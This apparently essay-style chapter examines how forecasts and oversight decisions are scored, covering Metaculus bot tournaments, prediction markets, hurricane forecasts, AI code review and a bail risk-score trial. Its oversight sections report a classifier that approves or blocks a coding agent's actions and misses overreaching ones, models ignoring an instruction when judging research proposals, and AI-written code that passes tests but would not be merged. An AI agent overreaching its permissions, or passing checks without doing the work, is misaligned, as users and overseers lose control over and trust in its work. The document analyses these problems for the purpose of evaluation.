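Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of different questions by giving human and automated forecasters the same ones at the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament that ran from January to April 2026. In it, 173 bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions automatically, forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions.

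Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, then combined their forecasts into a team. With so many bots, some will do well by luck, and choosing the team on the same 99 questions used to compare it with the Pros would have counted that luck as skill.

For questions with a fixed list of answers, the score for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

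where both probabilities are for the answer that turned out to be correct. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The earlier results below come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
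| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the correct answer a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%, too small to rule out chance. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A researcher who counted wins would therefore have reported a clear human victory, even though the average scores were nearly tied.

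Nine of the ten Pros still finished above every bot when Metaculus ranked each Pro and bot individually on the shared questions. That ranking adds up scores across questions, so a bot that skipped questions was at a disadvantage. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th by total score, but it would have come fifth by average score. Luck affects an average more when it covers fewer questions, so this doesn't show that the bot was better than most of the Pros.

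The bots and the Pros worked differently. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches in parallel, asked language models for forecasts and combined the results of several runs. A person can't research a question in five ways at once or easily give several hundred questions the same attention, so a contest with many questions and little time for each would favour the bots. The choice of news source seems to matter less. Metaculus gave 11 bots the same model and different search tools, and any differences in their scores could have been noise. This test reveals little about how much it helps to have news at all, or whether the Pros found better information than the bots did.

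Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but a bot could still look for a betting market on the same event and use its price.

Some other claims that models have matched superforecasters come from tests on questions that were already resolved. Metaculus distrusts these because the model can read information from after the event. A person forecasting before the event has a harder job than a model that may find the answer in a search.

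### Prizes for boldness

Bot developers in the spring tournament competed for $50,000. Prizes can change what an entrant should report, even under a proper scoring rule, because trying to come first is different from trying to get the best expected score.

Suppose 20 people enter a contest on five unrelated events, and all of them believe each event has a 70% chance. Only the best Brier score wins a prize. If everybody reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one entrant instead reports 95% for every event, that entrant will come first if all five happen, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Exaggerating worsens the entrant's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27 but more than triples the chance of a prize. A researcher who studied the winner's forecasts would conclude that the winner was overconfident, although the winner's private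 beliefs were accurate.

A long contest weakens the incentive to exaggerate forecasts. Over 300 questions, an entrant who always reported 95% for events with a 70% chance would almost certainly finish behind entrants who reported 70%. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score across all questions, so a few lucky answers are not enough to win. But an entrant who is well behind near the end of any contest may have a good reason to gamble.

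### Prices and bets

ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, used this price as a benchmark. By August 11, 2026, the contest had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to compare, 442 had scored worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

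A program that copied the price would therefore have beaten most of the field. The score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster whose results are close to the market's worked out each answer independently or started from the price and changed little. A company that needs forecasts about its own suppliers, for which no market exists, would learn little from the score of a system that depends on market prices.

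The price comes from bets, and how much people bet depends on their money and attitude to risk as well as their beliefs, so the price is not exactly anyone's forecast. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, which is why people usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

Manski showed in 2006 that a prediction market's price can differ widely from its traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each and bet everything on whichever side looks underpriced. Sixty of them believe the event has a 65% chance, and 40 believe it has a 10% chance. At 60 cents, the first group spends $6,000 on 10,000 contracts that pay if the event happens. The second group spends $4,000, at 40 cents each, on 10,000 contracts that pay if it doesn't. The two sides match, so the market price is 60 cents, even though the traders' average belief is only 43%.

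If traders have equal budgets and care only about expected profit, a price p means that a share p of them think the event's probability is above p. Their average belief can then be anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a price of 60 cents, it can be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that traders don't usually bet everything they have. If the value traders place on their wealth grows with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less as they get richer, they bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price for the same 100 traders is then 43 cents, exactly their average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices also stay close to average beliefs under many other plausible assumptions. The usual reading of prices is therefore a reasonable approximation, though it depends on how people bet. A price that matches the traders'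 average belief exactly is still only as accurate as that belief.

Betting also gives a different measure of a forecaster. Suppose there are two groups of 100 events, and two models give the following probabilities.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that happen | 90% | 50% |
| Market price | 90 cents | 40 cents |
| Model A's forecast | 90% | 40% |
| Model B's forecast | 70% | 55% |

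Model A has a better Brier score than model B, 0.175 compared with 0.191. But model A copies the market price, so its forecasts give no reason to bet, and someone who follows them earns nothing. Someone who follows model B buys one contract per event on the side that its forecast implies is underpriced. The bets against the first group cost $10 and return $10, and the bets on the second group cost $40 and return $50, for an overall profit of 20%.

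A bet is a decision, and the price is the threshold for choosing a side. Model B's forecasts for the first group were far too low, but those bets lost no money on average because the true probability was equal to the price. In the second group, model B was on the right side of the price and model A was not. A ranking by profit therefore rewards being on the right side of a wrong price, while a ranking by Brier score also rewards agreeing with the price when it is right. Profits also depend on how much a bettor stakes. A bettor with little capital could lose it all on the first group before the second paid off.

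Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. An investor with access to the price needs the ranking by profit, while someone who has only the forecasts needs the ranking by accuracy.

### Hurricane forecasts

Official forecasters work under pressures that contest entrants don't have. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with a careful reconstruction of what each storm did. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speeds.

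The Center's forecasters first used AI models in real time during the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's model.

| Average error in 2025 | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
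| Track, 1 day ahead (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| Track, 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Intensity, 1 day ahead (knots) | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Intensity, 3 days ahead | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Intensity, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go better than the official forecasts did, except at the longest range in the Atlantic and the shortest in the Pacific. The official forecasts of intensity were about as good as the model's in the Atlantic and better in the Pacific. The five-day figures rest on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same few storms. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available.

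The model's lead in track forecasting seems to have continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled for storms up to September 6. The model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones, and its intensity errors were similar. These figures probably depend mostly on Pacific storms, because the Atlantic season's only hurricane formed in October, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The Center released its own 2025 figures in March 2026, so its 2026 figures should come in spring 2027.

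Cangialosi and colleagues compare forecasters only with model output that was available before the deadline, so DeepMind's model did not win by having newer data. For most advanced models, this means taking an earlier run and shifting it to fit the storm's current position. The forecasters could also read DeepMind's forecast before writing their own. In September 2025, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Humberto Forecast Discussion Number 12* described the official track as closest to a blend of the DeepMind forecast, another AI forecast and the previous official forecast.

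The official forecast therefore often had a larger track error than one of its own inputs. In the experiments that Grove and Meehl describe, people who tried to improve on a formula's answer had a similar result. But the third input in the Humberto blend, the previous official forecast, was included for a reason that has little to do with accuracy.

### Small steps between advisories

The Center's forecasters deliberately limit how much they change a forecast from one advisory to the next. In their training slides, *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, Center staff members Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) call the previous official forecast "a strong constraint" on the new one and say that forecasters normally change it in small increments. Forecasters could lose credibility if they made a big change and then had to reverse it. Zelinsky and Pasch add that it is better to lag behind events a little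 than to go back and forth.

This policy dates back to at least 2011, when Berg and Brown's *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* told forecasters "Don't make any sudden moves!" unless they really have to. In *Improved “First-Guess” Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) contrast model developers, who often concentrate only on accuracy, with the Center, whose official forecasts must also keep the public's confidence. Cangialosi and colleagues add that people can plan more easily around a stable forecast.

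Small steps sometimes help accuracy as well. When Hurricane Dennis approached the Gulf Coast in 2005, the models first pointed to the western end of the Florida Panhandle. Six hours later, they shifted sharply west towards New Orleans. The forecasters moved the official track only as far as Alabama. Within another 12 hours most of the models had swung back east, and the official track was very close to the path the storm took.

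At other times the policy must cost accuracy, and a small calculation shows how much. Let g be the previous forecast and x the forecaster's best estimate now. Suppose the forecaster wants to keep the expected squared error small, but also counts c times the square of any change as a cost. The best forecast to issue is then

f = (x + c × g) / (1 + c).

A forecaster with c = 0 issues the best estimate, while one with c = 1 moves only halfway to it from the last forecast. If the best estimate is 60 miles west of the last forecast, the forecaster with c = 1 moves the track 30 miles west, which leaves it 30 miles from the best estimate. If the typical error of the best estimate is 50 miles, the typical error of the issued forecast is √(50² + 30²), or about 58 miles. That is 17% larger than it needed to be, although the forecaster's belief about the storm was as good as possible.

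That is about the size of DeepMind's 18% lead at three days in the Atlantic. The match is a coincidence of the numbers in the example, and Cangialosi and colleagues don't offer continuity as a reason for the lead. Forecasters followed the same policy when they competed with older models, and were still more accurate than most of them. In 2025 forecasters beat every model except DeepMind's in the Atlantic comparison at three days, so the policy can't explain why DeepMind's model did so much better than the rest.

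Accuracy is also one of the Center's goals. Its official target for 2025 was an average Atlantic track error of 52 nautical miles at two days, which it narrowly missed. At least part of the gap with DeepMind probably exists because the Center was worse at predicting where storms would go. The published errors don't show how large that part is, because they are calculated from the forecasts the Center issued, not from its forecasters' best estimates.

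Average track error doesn't measure how quickly or steadily forecasts settle on the correct track. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts shifted from one to the next. Franklin, quoted by Local 10, thought the official forecast had settled on the correct track faster and more consistently. An emergency manager might reasonably have preferred the official forecast.

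In October, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed towards southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The Center moved its track east on October 7, but EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the new track was still west of DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore two days later near Destin, in the Panhandle.

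But the Center considered more than its track when deciding whom to alert. It issued coastal watches partly because some models showed a faster, stronger storm further east. The track was a single best guess, subject to the policy of small steps, while the watches took account of places the storm was less likely to reach but could badly harm. A verification that scored only the track would not assess the decision to issue watches.

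### When one error costs more

Forecasters may also have a reason to aim too high or too low on purpose. Suppose the maximum wind when a storm reaches land is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120 knots, and a town will prepare for whatever single number the forecaster gives. Each knot of underestimation does three times as much harm as a knot of overestimation, because damage from an unexpectedly strong storm is worse than unneeded preparation.

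| Forecast | Average error | Average overestimate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 110 knots | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| 120 knots | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Forecasting the middle value, 100 knots, gives the smallest average error, but forecasting 110 knots does the least harm. A forecaster who chose 110 would lose an accuracy contest to one who chose 100, and would look biased because the forecasts would be 10 knots too high on average.

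The general rule resembles the one for the action threshold. Let U be the harm from each unit of underestimation and V the harm from each unit of overestimation. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the harm by U per unit if the outcome is higher and increases it by V per unit if the outcome is lower. The forecaster should keep raising the forecast until the probability that the outcome is at or below it reaches U / (U + V). In this example, that probability is 3/4, and 110 is the first value in the list to reach it. If U and V are equal, the rule gives the median.

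Economists have also used this reasoning in reverse, to infer from past forecasts how harmful a forecaster considers each kind of error. If outcomes come in below the forecast 80% of the time, the forecaster may be bad at the job or consider underestimates four times as harmful as overestimates. Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann showed in 2008 that standard tests of whether forecasters are rational have little power to distinguish these two explanations. When they allowed one kind of error to matter more than the other in survey forecasts of economic growth, they found that much of the apparent irrationality could have come from assuming that both were equally bad.

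A researcher can explain any constant bias by supposing that the forecaster considers errors in one direction worse than errors in the other by some ratio. As with judges' hidden aims, the researcher has to limit this explanation, for example by assuming that the ratio stays the same from case to case. If outcomes fall below the forecast 80% of the time in election years and 40% in other years, no single ratio explains both rates, and the forecaster has failed to use information that was available in advance.

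The Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane intensity in 2025 were on average 8.8 knots too low. If forecasters had treated underestimating a storm as worse than overestimating it, their forecasts should have been too high. Berg and Brown noted in 2011 that intensity forecasts tend to be conservative and rarely predict rapid changes.

Part of the low bias may come from the way the Center measures error. It averages the size of its misses, and forecasting the median minimizes that average. Because a few storms strengthen very quickly, the average outcome is higher than the median, so even a forecaster who gave a perfect median every time would be too low on average. The 2025 season had an unusually high share of such storms, including three that reached Category 5, the highest on the scale. In the previous five years, the average bias at the same range was only 1.6 knots.

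## Checking and approving the work of AI systems

Hurricane forecasters use an AI model's output as one input to a forecast they write themselves. In other kinds of work, the AI system does the whole task, and an overseer (a person or system) checks its work and can approve, correct or stop it.

Someone overseeing an AI system has to judge its work, for instance whether an answer is correct, a command would do damage or a plan is likely to fail. These judgments are predictions, and an evaluator can score them when the truth becomes known. The overseer also has to decide what happens next, with limited attention, incomplete knowledge of the task and some responsibility for any delay. An overseer who approves faulty work may have misjudged it, or may never have read it because something else was more urgent.

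Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight involves both judgment and decisions. To judge well, an overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The overseer should also be able to decide to disregard or reverse the output, not to use the system, or to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The oversight has to suit the risks and the context, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer may let through, or how much delay is acceptable to prevent one.

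### When a check is worthwhile

Checking takes time, so an overseer has to decide whether to look at all. Let p be the probability that a piece of work is faulty, M the loss if a fault gets through, s the share of faults that a check finds, and C the cost of checking. To keep things simple, suppose that checks never raise false alarms and that fixing a fault costs nothing once someone has found it. Approving the work unread has an expected loss of p × M. Checking it first has an expected loss of C + p × (1 − s) × M. Checking is therefore better when

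p > C / (s × M).

If a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of faults, and a missed fault takes ten hours to fix, checking saves time on average only when the risk of a fault is above 5 / (0.8 × 600), or about 1%. An overseer who approves work unread at a risk of 0.5% is deciding that a check isn't worth the time, not predicting that the work is sound. About one in 200 pieces of work approved this way will be faulty, and a researcher who counts each one as a misjudgment will underrate the overseer.

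The threshold also depends on how well the overseer spots faults. Someone who is tired or doesn't know the code might find only 20% of them. The threshold then rises to about 4%, because a check that finds so little is less often worth the five minutes. So an overseer who approves nearly everything may be careless, or may be sensibly skipping checks that would probably find little.

### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

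AI companies want models to do research on AI safety, and somebody will have to choose which of the models' ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make these choices as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals for 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

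The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident about both scores. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Other researchers, who had scored the proposals without talking to the first researcher, agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

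Someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so most of the models did no better than guessing. Fable 5 scored higher when it reasoned for longer, with 48% at its low effort setting and 60% at its maximum, but this was still well below the researchers.

However, the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to a colleague before settling on their scores. Before these discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time when all their judgments were counted, regardless of confidence. A reader raised this in the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, and one of its authors conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. Another reader thought that neither side had enough information, since the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web.

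Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the researchers' disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, and 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Two people could predict a project's results equally well and still disagree for this last reason, because it concerns what the results would be worth.

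The models also seem to have judged the proposals by a different criterion from the researchers. Both were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often based their choice on the question anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same runs, it agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where random guessing would average nine. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Ignoring an instruction is a fault in an overseer, but a different one from being unable to recognise good research.

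### What agreement with experts can show

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the reference standard in this test is one researcher's opinion. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% then implies that a is about 87%. A perfect judge of research would score about 87% on the test, because the preferences used as the answer key would be wrong about 13% of the time. A model that scored 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

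These figures depend on the researchers making independent mistakes. If they all overrate the same fashionable technique, they will often agree even though they are wrong, and a model that doesn't overrate it will score lower. To find out whether agreement reflects good judgment or a shared mistake, someone would have to carry out the proposals that experts rejected as well as those they liked. Otherwise the results would suffer from selective labels, because outcomes would be known only for the proposals experts liked.

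The test is still useful to a company that wants a model to stand in for its researchers' feedback. When one researcher has a clear preference, another researcher will predict it better than the models tested so far. The test doesn't measure whether the researchers or the models would choose more productive research.

Models can learn to predict scientists' preferences if they have enough examples. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes small models trained on scientists' ratings of research ideas. For pairs of ideas they had not seen, the biology and social-science models matched a scientist's preference 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and on whether the rating was for novelty, feasibility or probability. Human reviewers agreed with one another 61% of the time. The models had an advantage because they had learned from many scientists'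 ratings, while each reviewer was giving a personal opinion. Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' preferences to their models' prompts, which helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The way a study measures agreement can also change the result. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges' rankings of research proposals matched a human panel's less closely than individual reviewers' rankings did, even when the AI judges' scores were close to the panel's. If the panel gives three proposals 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, a model that gives them 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4 is off by only 0.13 points on average but reverses the order. Someone who relied on the model's scores and had money for just one proposal would fund the one the panel ranked last.

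*TasteVal* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, in which humans and AI models both plan experiments instead of predicting what experts think of them. At least two human experts attempt each task, with the same time, computing budget and AI model to write the code. The human standard is the best expert attempt at each task, which is harder to beat than a typical attempt. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat the better of two experts on only about a third of the tasks.

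### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked permission by default before running a command on a user's computer or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them, so it built a language-model classifier to approve or block actions in the user's place. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons through the flagged actions and allows those it considers safe. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

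| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The users' 93% approval rate and the classifier's 17% error rate don't show which is the better overseer, because an approval rate doesn't measure mistakes. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Users who approve 93% of the requests refuse 700, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none. A perfect overseer would refuse only the ten dangerous requests and approve 99.9%. Users also refuse harmless requests because they have changed their minds or would prefer another method, and the classifier doesn't have to consider either.

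The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed, and it includes some actions because a person caught them. The classifier missed about nine of the 52, but the set is so small that the classifier's true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

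Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless block. Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage avoids 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 800 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If each one wastes a minute, the second stage is worthwhile as long as the average missed danger does less harm than losing about 13 hours. That may be true for a hobby project, but probably not for a bank's customer database.

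In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. A user who oversees the agent has an advantage here because they know what they meant by the instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action themselves.

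### The same dangerous commands

Few people seem to check permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% and describes an experiment that compared people and auto mode's classifier on the same cases. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

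| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than the classifier did alone. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

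This is good evidence that software can do better than people at approving a long series of routine requests. It is weaker evidence about whether people can recognise a dangerous command, because many testers probably never read it. A researcher could find out by showing people the same commands one at a time and asking how dangerous each one is.

The testers also had less at stake than most users. They were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A tester who noticed the command might reasonably have assumed it could do no harm there. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the experiment compares only one of the two kinds of error.

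Anthropic, which sells the product, also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The overall rate of harm in each mode also depends on what share of its sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, they would catch about six harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and seven with the classifier. People also choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for risky work.

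Claude Code users are more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of plans for whole tasks compared with 3% of single actions. Plans come up less often, and the user knows better than any classifier whether a plan matches what they want. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems a company depends on.

### Passing tests and merging code

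When an agent finishes writing software, automated tests can check whether it works. In an open-source project, a maintainer then decides whether to merge it into the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that tests and maintainers often disagree. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them who had written what. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems from past projects and automated tests grade the results.

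The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

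Some of this gap exists because maintainers have a different job from the tests. They and their colleagues will have to read and modify the code for years, so they may turn down a working change that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainers found that a change didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The tests were meant to detect these faults and missed them, so the human reviewers did better.

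A maintainer may ask for changes to code that is nearly ready when the author can fix a small flaw the same day, so a request for changes isn't necessarily a rejection. METR checked whether this explained the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test scores by counting code as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

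The models in the study had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so the results don't show that people write better code than models. METR warns against comparing the two. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one change, and these tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems.

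### Reviewers' limited time

METR paid its maintainers by the hour to review each change. Reviewers in a company have to fit reviews around their other work, and AI has given them much more to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. By April 2026, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many code changes in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

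| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on 21% of the changes, but the total had grown 3.1 times, so the number of commented changes rose by about two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved many more without comment. The lower percentage reflects the larger amount of code and does not show that the reviewers had become careless.

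The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. Reviewing code also teaches other developers how it works, a benefit that a count of reversed changes does not measure.

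*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged code changes in each quarter since early 2024. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half for both kinds of change.

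*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some developers see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from speeding up software development, while others insist that people must stay accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

Software that judges code well could also help people decide which changes to read. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week. A careful review takes an hour and finds 80% of faulty changes, while a glance takes five minutes and finds 10%. With ten changes a week, the reviewer can read them all carefully and catch 80% of the faulty ones. With 20, the reviewer has time for only nine careful reviews and 11 glances, and catches about 42%, despite being as skilled as before. If an automated check could rank the changes so that the nine riskiest included 80% of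 the faulty ones, the reviewer would catch 66% in the same ten hours.

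## Trials that measure the decision and its outcome

Whether a ranking of risky work helps a reviewer depends on what the reviewer does with it, which a randomised trial can measure. Researchers randomly choose which cases a person handles with a model's help, then count what the person did and what happened afterwards. The two groups of cases should be alike in everything else, including private information that never reaches the records. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the model's help caused the difference.

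People in such a trial also keep doing their own jobs, with the usual incentives and limits, so nobody has to treat their actions as forecasts. Liu and colleagues describe two trials with different results. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. In an older trial, researchers randomised which employment caseworkers could see a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it, which no test of the tool's accuracy could have revealed.

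### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for analysing such trials and applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judicial officer there, called a commissioner, decides how to release people awaiting trial, either on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or on cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

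The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It uses age, criminal history and the current charge to rate a person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A separate formula combines these predictions with local policy, law and resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The recommendation therefore depends on someone's judgment of how much each outcome matters, as well as on the predicted risks.

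Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain how the county assigned cases between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The commissioner and both lawyers received a printout of the scores and recommendation if the case number was even, and the software blocked printing if it was odd. Everyone in the courtroom could see the number, so they could notice a mistake, and no official could think of a way to manipulate it.

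One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases. Hanson relied on the scores but paid less attention to the recommendation, suspecting that it came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. Hanson also thought the tool improved the decisions, telling the researchers "I'd be astonished" to learn that it had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

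### Decisions with and without the score

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The table uses figures from the 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Commissioner's decision | Tool's recommendation | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout provided (948 cases) |
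|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 70% of the time without the printout and 76% with it. About 25% of people in both groups were given cash bail.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then committed a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed none on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly (the problem of selective labels), but random assignment makes it possible to measure how much its rate changed.

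Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with these results.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 180 | 170 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 570 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

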